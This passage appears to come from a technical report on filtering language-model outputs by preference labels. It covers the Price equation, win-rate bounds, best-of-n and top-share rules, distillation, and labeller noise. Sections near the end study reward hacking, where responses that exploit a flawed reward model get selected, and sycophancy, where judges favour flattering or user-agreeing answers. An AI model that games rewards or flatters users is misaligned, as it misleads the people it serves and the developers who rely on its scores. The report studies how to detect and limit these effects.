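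A yes-or-no trait counts as 1 or 0, so its mean is the share of responses that have it. For the trait "is answer A", the covariance with w is 0.2 × (0.77 − 0.5) = 0.054, and the formula gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.054 = 0.308, which is A's probability in the target distribution. Applying the formula to each answer in this way gives the whole target distribution.

Under the winner rule, the change in a trait also equals the gain in win rate times the slope of the best-fitting straight line for the trait against w, even if the points lie far from that line. In the example, the slope is 16.2/0.0243, or about 667 tokens, so each percentage point gained in win rate comes with about 6.7 extra tokens.

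The trait can also be a second labeller's average preference. A developer who filters with a cheap judge model but cares about what people think can set t to people's w. If the two sets of average preferences have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, the gain measured by people's preferences will be 60 percent of the gain measured by the judge's.

### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists know this formula as the Price equation, after George Price, a former chemist who turned to evolutionary theory. Price (1970) wrote it as

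Δq = Cov(z,q) / z̄,

where q is the frequency of a gene in an individual, z is the number of offspring the individual has and z̄ is the average number. The keep probability takes the place of the number of offspring, and the keep rate takes the place of the average. One of Price's own examples has nothing to do with genes. If students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and the course leaves IQs unchanged, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish.

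*The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after Price's death, extends the idea to selection of every kind, including picking apples from a set. Price does not count random choice as selection, just as a shopper would not call eggs "selected" if the box had been filled at random. In the formula, random choice has zero covariance with any trait. Price also describes a prospector who picks rocks by the gold visible in them. If silver tends to occur with gold, those rocks will also be richer in silver, even though the prospector can't see it. Length in the earlier example corresponds to the silver here.

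The full equation adds a second term to the covariance. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the covariance the selection term and the second the transmission term, which accounts for systematic differences between parents and their offspring. The transmission term is zero for the target because kept responses are exact copies of sampled ones. A similar term can appear after training, because the learned distribution can have a different mean from the target's. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, however, the win rates from fine-tuning on winners were in line with the predictions.

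For a preference filter, the equation can serve as a prediction. The rule and the labeller fix the keep probabilities before training starts, so a developer can estimate the covariance from a small sample and forecast the result of a large run. Some biologists consider the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to saying that a football team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it is an identity and not a prediction, but defends it as a general definition of selection.

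Theorem 5.1 has a counterpart in biology, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version in *The Price Equation Program*, selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness, where fitness is the factor by which a type's frequency is multiplied. Under the winner rule that factor is 2w, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 Var(w), so selection raises its mean to 1 + 4 Var(w). Half of this is the win rate in Theorem 5.1. The match is expected, because the target distribution comes from Bayes' rule, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) treats natural selection and Bayesian updating as special cases of one scheme.

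### Why keeping winners can't take the win rate above two thirds

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate in Theorem 5.1 stays below 1 if the base model can give three or more responses. Average preferences lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25, and it reaches this maximum only if they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That can't happen with three responses, because at most one can always beat the other two and at most one can always lose to them, which leaves one in between. In practice, even two responses are enough to keep the variance below its maximum, since a response is sometimes compared with a copy of itself and so can't always win.

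The win rate cannot exceed 2/3. Their paper does not derive this limit, but the derivation below uses only three responses and no algebra.

Draw three responses from the base model and have the labeller judge all three pairs, each independently of the others. Keep the winner of the first pair and look at how it did against the third response. The third is a fresh response from the base model, so the chance that the kept one beats it is exactly the target's win rate. If one of the three responses beats both of the others, it is equally likely to be any of them. With probability 2/3 it was in the first pair, in which case it is the kept response and wins again. With probability 1/3 it is the third response, and the kept one loses. The only other possibility is a cycle, in which each response beats one of the others and loses to the other. The kept response has already had its one win, so it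 loses to the third. Writing c for the chance of a cycle,

win rate = (2/3)(1 − c).

Statisticians call such a cycle a circular triad. *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane, 2024) credits Kendall and Babington Smith with being the first to count them, in a 1940 paper on paired comparisons. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) lists the eight possible outcomes of comparing three objects in pairs. In six of them one object beats both others, and the remaining two are circular. If the labeller tosses a coin every time, all eight are equally likely, so c is 1/4 and the win rate is 1/2, as it should be for labels that carry no information.

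In the running example, c is 0.177, and (2/3) × 0.823 is again 0.549. The labeller on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and triples of three different answers contribute only 0.020 to c. Another 0.117 comes from triples with two identical answers and 0.040 from triples with three, where coin tosses and unreliable verdicts easily form a cycle. If the labeller always ranked A above B above C, only the 0.040 would remain, and the win rate would be 0.64.

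Perfectly reliable labels can also be useless. Suppose that the base model gives three answers equally often, and the labeller always prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Every answer has an average preference of one half, so the variance is zero, c is 1/4 and keeping winners changes nothing, just as if the labels were random.

The win rate approaches 2/3 when the labeller has a strict ranking and the base model almost never repeats itself. The average preferences are then evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Moon's theorem about tournaments, which also bounds the KL divergence of the winner rule, gives the same upper limit of 2/3. Zhang and Ranganath note that in this case their theorem agrees with an earlier result by Gui and colleagues on best-of-n with n = 2. Taking the best of more than two responses raises this limit.

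*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that cycles are common in judge models' verdicts, vary between models and tasks, and get worse with weaker judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured a cycle rate of 0.020 in one set of GPT-4o labels. If c were that low for a base model's own responses, keeping winners would give a win rate of 0.653. However, those labels used the mean of the judge's distribution of verdicts, and a single verdict drawn from that distribution would be noisier.

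Fewer cycles don't always mean better labels. In the same work, judges that compared two texts directly formed more cycles when they reasoned step by step, even though they were more accurate. A reward model that gives every response a different score never forms a cycle. If the higher-scoring response always wins the pair, Theorem 5.1 predicts a win rate of 2/3 for any base model that doesn't repeat itself, even if the scores are meaningless. Because this win rate measures only the reward model's agreement with itself, a developer has to use a second labeller's preferences as the trait to learn anything about quality.

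### Estimating the change from a pilot batch

The cycle formula lets us estimate the win rate before training. We can sample three responses to each of, say, 300 prompts, have the labeller judge all three pairs, and count the prompts where one response beats both others. The estimate is two thirds of the share of such prompts. In the running example, we would expect about 247 of the 300, which gives 0.549. The standard error is about 0.015, so 900 labels are enough to distinguish the gain over 0.5 from zero but not to measure it precisely. Four times as many prompts would halve the error.

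With more responses per prompt, the developer can count cycles from the number of wins alone. Each triple without a cycle contains exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with s wins plays this role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Harris and McShane state the result as a theorem: with n responses, the number of cycles is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

In an example from Kendall and Babington Smith's paper, a dog chose between six foods, offered in pairs. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces the results. Meat and chocolate won four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. In 15 of the 20 triples, one food beat both others. The other 5 are cycles, which is the average number that random choices would produce. If the foods were six responses to a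 prompt, the estimated win rate would be (2/3) × (15/20) = 0.5, which is no gain.

Calculating the variance directly from the dog's choices would give a different answer. The foods won 80, 80, 40, 40, 40 and 20 percent of their comparisons. These shares have a variance of 0.05, which Theorem 5.1 would turn into a win rate of 0.6. But some foods would win more than others even if a coin toss decided each comparison, so the plain variance includes luck as well as preference. Comparing each response more times reduces this error, and counting triples avoids it.

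Traits that a program can measure from the text, such as length, are easier to predict. Under the winner rule, the earlier comparison of winners with losers also works for averages, and the predicted change is half the difference between the two. In the example, winners average 242.4 tokens and losers 177.6, so the predicted rise is 32.4 tokens. With 500 labelled pairs, the standard error is about 3 tokens. For other filters, the developer can run the filter on the pilot batch and subtract the mean of all the responses from the mean of the kept ones. This estimates Cov(a,t)/α without calculating the covariance or α separately.

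The same method works for win rate if the labeller compares each kept response with a new response to the same prompt. Reusing the comparison from the filtering step would be circular, because every kept winner won that comparison.

If the keep rate varies between prompts, the subtraction has to happen within each prompt, before averaging. Suppose two prompts have equal numbers of sampled responses, all 100 tokens long for the first prompt and all 500 for the second. If the filter keeps every response to the first and a random half of the responses to the second, the mean length falls from 300 tokens to 233. But the target distribution for each prompt is still the same as the base model's, so fine-tuning should not shorten the responses to either prompt.

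### Why varied responses gain more

By Theorem 5.1, the gain is proportional to the variance of w, so it is small if the labeller likes all of the base model's responses about equally. If the base model in the example gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the same labeller and rule would produce a variance of 0.0062 and a win rate of 0.512. The gain would then be about a quarter of the original.

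Better labels can't make up for this. If the labeller ranks the answers strictly, only triples of three identical answers can form cycles, and they do so a quarter of the time. The win rate is then

2/3 − (1/6) Σ_y p(y|x)³.

A base model that gives one answer 90 percent of the time can therefore reach a win rate of at most about 0.545, even with a perfect labeller. Responses with different wording, such as paraphrases of one explanation, count as the same answer here if the labeller can't tell which is better.

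Other filters face a similar limit. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a keep probability with mean α has a standard deviation of at most √(α(1 − α)). Theorem 5.2 therefore implies that

gain in win rate ≤ sd(w) × √((1 − α)/α).

At a keep rate of one half, the gain is at most the standard deviation of w, which is 0.156 in the running example. Keeping every A and 60 percent of the Bs gives a gain of 0.108.

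Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers could benefit from labeling responses that vary more in how preferred they are. They suggest this may explain the success of a 2023 method by Li and colleagues. That method uses backtranslation to produce a wider set of responses than the model's own, then filters them.

But variety helps only if it includes better responses, because the gain in the theorems is relative to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose a developer raises the temperature, and this turns two fifths of the Bs into muddled Cs. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the variance of w rises to 0.0271. Keeping winners now gives a win rate of 55.4 percent against the high-temperature model, slightly above the 54.9 percent it gave against the original model before the temperature change. Against the original model, however, the new target wins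 only 52.1 percent of the time. It also gives the muddled answer 36 percent of the time, more often than the original model did before any filtering.

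## Choosing how many responses to sample and how strictly to select

Keeping the winner of each pair can raise the win rate to at most two thirds, so a developer who wants a larger gain needs a stricter rule. Stricter rules use more samples for each response they keep and move the target further from the base model. Rules differ in how much they raise the win rate for a given number of samples or a given distance from the base model.

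### Best-of-n

Suppose that a reward model gives every response a different score and that the base model never writes the same response twice. Let F(y) be the rank of y, meaning the share of the base model's responses that score lower, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n keeps y if all n − 1 competitors score lower, which has probability F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. It keeps one response in n, so Lemma G.2 gives

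target(y|x) = n p(y|x) F(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

The ranks of the base model's responses are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so a response at rank u becomes n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The rank is also the average preference when the reward model judges, which makes the win rate

∫₀¹ u · n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument, similar to the earlier one with three responses. The kept response loses only if the opponent is the best of all n + 1 responses, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

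The KL divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the target. The average of ln u there is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Meta's usual range for Llama 3, 10 to 30 samples, therefore corresponds to win rates from 0.909 to 0.968 and divergences from 1.40 to 2.43 nats. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 2 samples to 4 adds 13 percentage points to the win rate, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 4.

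Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the base model can give the same response more than once. In that case, the probability of y under best-of-n is the chance that all n samples score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower. In the running example, the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If a reward model always ranks A above B above C, best-of-n gives C with probability 0.3ⁿ, B with probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ and A with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

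| n | Win rate without repeats | KL without repeats | A, B, C in the example | Win rate in the example | KL in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.360, 0.550, 0.090 | 0.640 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.590, 0.402, 0.008 | 0.753 | 0.522 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 0.972, 0.028, 0.000 | 0.890 | 1.455 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.175 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.900 | 1.609 |

The divergence in the example reaches its maximum of ln 5, or 1.609 nats, when the model always writes A, but the formula's value grows without limit.

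If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and 64 samples, the error is below 0.01 nats, so the formula works well for long free-form answers, but it fails for short ones. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula already noticeably overstated the divergence at about 20 samples.

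### Keeping a fixed top share

The quantilizer described earlier keeps the top share q of the base model's responses, those at or above a cut-off score. Their ranks are spread evenly between 1 − q and 1, so the win rate is 1 − q/2. The divergence is ln(1/q), the maximum for any filter that keeps the same share. On average, the quantilizer needs 1/q samples for each response it keeps.

Keeping the top half takes two samples per kept response, the same as best-of-2. Its win rate is 0.75, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2, but its target lies further from the base model, at 0.693 nats instead of 0.193. A cut-off can discard both responses in a pair when both are poor and keep both when both are good, whereas best-of-2 always keeps exactly one.

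When both methods use n samples, best-of-n loses 1/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the base model and the top share loses 1/(2n), about half as many when n is large. Best-of-n therefore needs up to twice the samples to reach the same win rate. At that win rate, its divergence from the base model is lower by at most 1 − ln 2, or 0.307 nats. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n gives a better win rate for a given divergence, while the cut-off gives a higher reward for a given amount of computation.

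Each prompt needs its own cut-off, or the rule may keep nothing for hard prompts. A developer who doesn't know the right cut-off in advance can rank a batch of responses and keep the top part, but the win rate then depends on the batch size. Keeping the best 2 of 4 gives a win rate of 0.70 and a divergence of 0.297 nats. The win rate rises to 0.735 for the best 8 of 16 and 0.746 for the best 32 of 64, although all three rules keep half of the samples.

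A developer who instead draws responses one at a time until one passes can estimate the divergence by counting draws. If the m-th draw passes, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), or zero when m is 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate averages ln(1/q).

### Aiming at an exponential tilt

The exponential tilt, p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) rescaled to sum to 1, has the highest average reward of any distribution equally far from the base model. Strict rejection sampling samples from it by accepting each response with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward of any response the base model can produce. In the running example with β = 0.1, this took about four samples per kept response, but it can take far more. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the method can need about exp(R/β) samples when rewards range from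 0 to R, which is about 22,000 samples for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, built a training method called RSO on this rule. They started from a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters and a larger model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt.
2. Score each response by the log-odds that the larger model prefers it to a fixed baseline response.
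3. Go through the candidates, accepting each with the probability above, but with r_max replaced by the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted.
4. Stop after eight acceptances.
5. Pair up the accepted responses, have the larger model label each pair, and train on the labelled pairs.

Unlike filtered fine-tuning, which imitates the accepted responses, the last step trains the model to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Because of the substitution in step 3, the accepted responses follow the tilt exactly only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that a very large β accepts everything, while β near zero accepts only the top scorers, which is what Llama 2's developers called rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.5 and advise a larger value when the reward model is less reliable. On summarization and dialogue, automatic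 judges and human raters rated RSO above two methods that train on preference pairs without this sampling step.

Soft best-of-n avoids the need for r_max. It draws n responses and keeps response i with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ),

where λ plays the part of β. As λ goes to zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows it becomes a random choice. With n = 2 and λ = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry model, so keeping the winners chosen by a noisy Bradley–Terry labeller already amounts to soft best-of-2.

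For a fixed λ, the distribution approaches the exponential tilt as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining divergence, measured from the tilt, by

ln(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. In the running example with λ = 0.1, V is 2.60, so the remaining divergence is at most 0.15 nats with 16 samples and 0.04 with 64. The paper also proves that no better rate than 1/n is possible in general. The guarantee weakens quickly for small λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 16 samples ensure a divergence below 0.1 nats only when λ is at least 0.5.

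### The rules side by side

The next table uses rank as the reward and applies when responses never repeat. The "Multiplier" column gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the base probability of a response at rank u. For the tilt, β = 0.278 gives a win rate of 0.75.

| Rule | Multiplier | Samples per kept response | Win rate | KL (nats) | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2u | 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | One pairwise label |
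| Top half | 2 if u > ½, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.693 | A score and its cut-off |
| Best-of-3 | 3u² | 3 | 0.75 | 0.432 | The best of three |
| Strict rejection, β = 0.278 | proportional to exp(u/β) | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.409 | A score and its maximum |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.278 | tends to the tilt | n | tends to 0.75 | tends to 0.409 | A score |

Best-of-3 comes within 0.023 nats of the tilt, which is the best possible for this win rate, and uses fewer samples. This helps explain why developers seldom use strict rejection. Best-of-n also needs only pairwise comparisons. A labeller can find the best of n responses in a knockout with n − 1 comparisons, provided that the comparisons are consistent. The tilt needs scores whose differences are meaningful. Doubling every score has the same effect on the tilt as halving β, but doesn't change best-of-n or the top share.

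Ignoring the size of the scores becomes a weakness when average reward matters more than win rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Until n reaches about 50, best-of-n gets much less reward than the best possible at the same divergence, because it treats the small gap in reward between the worst and middle responses the same as the large gap between the middle and best.

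As Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) observe in *BOND*, best-of-n, like other filters, is a tilt for a reshaped reward, here ln F with β = 1/(n − 1). Because of the logarithm, a rise in rank from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1, so best-of-n mainly avoids bad responses and does less to favor the best responses over good ones. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) show that best-of-n roughly matches the ordinary tilt when scores follow a bell curve. Their formula gives a β of 0.62 standard deviations of the score for 16 samples and 0.45 for 64.

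### More samples with an imperfect reward model

All these win rates use the reward model to decide which response wins. Win rates based on human judgments can behave very differently, because the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses in a large batch.

Suppose one response in 200 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a higher score than any unflawed response, though people would rank it at the bottom. The reward model and people agree on all other responses. Best-of-n then selects a flawed response whenever at least one of the n samples is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

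| n | Win rate by the reward model | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.662 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 0.871 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.715 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.278 |

The true win rate peaks at 14 samples. At 64 it is lower than at 4, and at 256 the filtered data are much worse than the base model's own output. The win rate estimated by the reward model keeps rising throughout. An ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal this problem, since the reward model agrees with people on 99 percent of random pairs. By comparison, the preference model in RSO agreed with held-out human labels on 73 percent of summarization pairs.

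Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. Most of them study best-of-n as a way to answer users directly, but the selected responses follow the same distribution when used as training data.

Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses to each of a set of questions with checkable answers, drew random batches of up to 8,192 from these, and used one of four reward models to select the best response in each batch. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results depended heavily on the reward model. With batches of 8,192, the responses selected by the smallest reward model were 12 percent less accurate, in relative terms, than single responses from the base model. The other three reward models raised accuracy by 22, 58 and 64 percent. On the harder MATH problems, the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 20 percent and the other three raised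 it by between 47 and 133 percent. On GSM8K, accuracy with the smallest reward model rose at first and then fell as the batch grew.

Their theory explains the peak. They define ε as the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. The shortfall from a good comparison model has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response, while the other grows in proportion to ε√n because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best n is proportional to ε^(−2/3) and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). For example, if the error falls to an eighth, the best n quadruples and the shortfall falls to a quarter.

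Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, while another rule can make the shortfall shrink in proportion to ε itself. Their rule drops every response that scores below a threshold. It multiplies the base probability of each remaining response by the difference between its score and the threshold, divided by β. This multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so a single overrated response gains less. The rule also needs only about R/β samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10 where the exponential tilt could need 22,000. With the weak reward model on GSM8K, it raised Mistral's accuracy by 4 percent, while best-of-n lowered it by 12. With the best reward model, it raised accuracy by 53 percent, compared with 64 for best-of-n. The comparison somewhat favoured the new rule, because the team tuned β for it but left best-of-n at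 8,192 samples.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion of an earlier paper, which Block also worked on, that best-of-n is inferior. The proof against best-of-n relies on rare responses with very high true reward, which can greatly affect an average but hardly affect a win rate. They argue that when people only compare responses, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true preference on pairs from the base model, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor. The experiments on GSM8K and MATH can't resolve the disagreement, because answers there are either right or wrong, and both papers agree that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

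Neither paper defends a large n. Under best-of-n no response becomes more than n times as likely, so a disagreement rate of ε among random pairs can grow to at most nε among the comparisons that decide the win rate. One step in Sriraman and Block's proof therefore gives

true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nε.

With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed value is highest at nine samples, where it is 0.81. At a disagreement rate of 0.25, the bound guarantees no improvement. Best-of-n could still help with such a reward model, because ordinary mistakes are spread over all ranks and do less damage than the bound allows for.

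As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose the top-share rule, which draws N responses and picks one at random from the best N/M, with M fixed. Extra samples then make the cut-off more accurate without making the selection stricter, and the guarantee no longer worsens as N grows. In the example with one flawed response in 200, keeping the top sixteenth gives a true win rate of about 0.894 for any large N, compared with 0.869 for best-of-16. The developer still has to choose M well. If the rule keeps only the top sixty-fourth, a third of the kept responses are flawed and the true win rate drops to 0.68.

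### Finding where the peak lies

Quality can start to fall at quite small numbers of samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. A quarter of the preference labels in that simulation were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree.

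The possible benefit of sampling more responses grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a bell curve, even always picking the best of n responses raises quality by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average. This limit is 2.35 for 16 samples and 2.88 for 64, so quadrupling the samples raises it by less than a quarter.

A pilot batch can locate the peak without a separate experiment for every n. The developer samples many responses to each prompt, ranks them with the reward model, and has a more trusted labeller judge responses from across the ranks. This gives a curve Q(u) of true quality against rank. The expected quality under best-of-n is then

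∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

so one curve predicts the result for every n, and its average above 1 − q predicts the result of keeping the top share q. The judgements have to include enough top-ranked responses. With 64 samples, 47 percent of the winners come from the top 1 percent of the base model's output, and with 16 samples 15 percent do.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if Q rises and then falls, the expected quality also has a single peak in n. Each extra sample shifts weight towards the falling end of the curve, so once one more sample stops helping, no larger batch will help either. A developer can therefore raise n step by step and stop at the first decline, provided the measurements are precise enough to tell a decline from noise. The guarantee can fail when quality is averaged over mixed prompts. If easy prompts peak early and hard ones late, the averaged curve may have more than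 one peak, so it is safer to plot each group separately.

For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the decline to the upper tails of two score distributions. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers are more likely to score above 1 (50 percent versus 31 percent). But incorrect answers are 17 times as likely to score above 4, and the highest-scoring answer in a large enough batch will usually come from that range. The paper derives a warning signal that uses only the reward scores. The signal works when the scores form two separate peaks, and the paper leaves open what to do when incorrect answers score higher on average.

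Developers can also soften the selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that with a flawed reward model, soft best-of-n works best at an intermediate temperature for each n, because a sharper choice gains more reward but is also more affected by the reward model's errors. Ichihara and colleagues analyse another approach, which subtracts a penalty from each response's score in proportion to its average distance in meaning from the rest of the batch. This favours high-scoring responses that resemble what the model usually writes. In their experiments, a simpler penalty based on length did as well or better.

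### Distilling best-of-n into a model

Best-of-n sampling at inference requires generating n responses for every answer. Distillation trains a model to produce the winners directly, so one sample is enough. Fine-tuning on the winners, as in Llama 2, is a form of distillation. Maximum likelihood training minimizes a KL divergence that mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to responses in the target distribution.

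BOND, which Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, adds the divergence in the other direction, which penalizes responses that are rare under the target distribution. The method computes this divergence by estimating a response's rank, comparing its score with those of a few samples from the base model. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, weighting the two directions equally reduced both divergences, while training on the winners alone produced lower-ranked responses. The final version of BOND targets only best-of-2, but relative to a slowly updated copy of the model, so the improvements accumulate. Google used it to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models in 2024.

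BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues published the same year, fine-tunes a model on the best response in each batch. It also applies direct preference optimization to pairs of the best and worst responses, which raises the probability of the best relative to the worst. This trains the model on responses that a plain filter would discard.

Later papers cite these methods mainly as background, while reports such as NVIDIA's on Nemotron 3 Ultra still describe the simpler practice of fine-tuning on the best candidate. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) instead trains the model to maximize the expected reward of the best of k samples, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems can make best-of-n less effective at large n. The model still writes several responses, and a selector chooses among them. In tests on coding tasks, this training improved best-of-n results.

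## Choosing the labeller and the pairs and prompts that survive

A stricter rule moves the model further toward whatever the labels favour, so the labeller's mistakes matter more. Random mistakes only weaken the selection. Mistakes that favour some trait of the responses, such as length, make that trait more common in the target. The developer's choice of which pairs and prompts to leave out also changes what the model learns, even when every label is right.

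### Random errors

Suppose that an error flips each label with probability e. A response that would have won with probability w now wins with probability

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5).

If the labeller flips each label at random with probability e, the distance of every average preference from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the filter keeps the winner of each pair, the covariance between the keep probability and the true average preference is multiplied by the same factor, and so is the gain in win rate.

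In the running example, A is clear, B is rambling and C is muddled. Keeping winners raises the win rate by 4.9 percentage points, but flipping a quarter of the labels halves that gain to 2.4 points. The target probabilities for A, B and C become 0.254, 0.500 and 0.246, and the KL divergence from the base model falls from 0.047 to 0.012 nats. More labelled pairs would not recover the lost gain, because the noise has moved the target back towards the base model.

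Repeated labelling helps. If three labellers each err independently a quarter of the time, their majority vote is wrong 15.6 percent of the time, which preserves 69 percent of the gain, compared with 50 percent for a single labeller.

Noise also reduces the measured gain. If the same noisy labeller judges the result, the factor 1 − 2e applies a second time, and the measured gain in the example is 1.2 points. A developer who knows e can divide this by 1 − 2e to recover the true gain.

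Position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever response comes first or second, acts as noise when the order is random. A judge that picks the first response in a fifth of pairs, whatever the responses contain, then has the same effect as flipping a tenth of the labels at random. Two independent samples from the base model are already in random order. Position bias is more harmful when the order depends on which model wrote each response. The second model introduced earlier beats the base model 61.7 percent of the time, but if its responses always came first, this judge would prefer them 69.4 percent of the time.

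A developer can find the verdicts that depend on position by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped. Dropping the pairs with contradictory verdicts restores the full gain but removes a fifth of the pairs. Position is most likely to decide close comparisons, so dropping these pairs also removes near-ties, with consequences described below.

### Errors that favour a trait

The winner of a pair has a trait if both responses have it, or if only one has it and that one wins. So if a share ε of the base model's responses to a prompt have the trait, and such a response beats one without it with probability s, the share among the winners is

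ε² + 2ε(1 − ε)s = ε + ε(1 − ε)(2s − 1).

For example, suppose half of the responses open with a compliment to the user, regardless of their quality. In 60 percent of pairs, the judge considers only the compliment, choosing at random if both responses or neither have one. It judges the remaining pairs fairly. The flattering response then wins 80 percent of the pairs in which only one response has a compliment, and the share of flattering responses rises from 50 percent to 65 percent in the kept data. The gain in quality falls from 4.9 points to 1.9. Flipping 30 percent of the labels at random would reduce the gain by the same amount but leave the share of flattering responses at 50 percent.

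Because of the factor ε(1 − ε), a filter has little effect on a trait that is very rare or nearly universal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same factor for the exponential tilt. If a model almost never shows sycophancy (agreement with a user's stated belief even when it is false), selection can do little to amplify the trait.

### How large the biases are

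To measure a bias, researchers need pairs that differ in one trait and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one trait at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models, three judge models and human annotators then chose between the versions. There were 100 pairs per trait, and three people annotated each pair. The judge models preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. By the formula above, one round of keeping the winners picked by such a judge would raise the share of flattering responses from 50 percent to between 62 and 68 percent.

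Across all five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. A strong preference for a trait isn't always an error. The models chose the version with lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of those pairs. Disagreement was over 50 percent for both vague answers and jargon.

Reward models can be biased toward either long or short responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer with both a concise and a wordy correct one. The oldest model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, penalized wordy answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Filtering with one of these newer models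 would make responses shorter but somewhat less accurate.

Fein and colleagues also tested reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Hedging the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy varied by 2 to 28 percent depending on the position of the correct option. Swapping the order of two responses would not remove this position bias, because the bias depends on which option a response picks.

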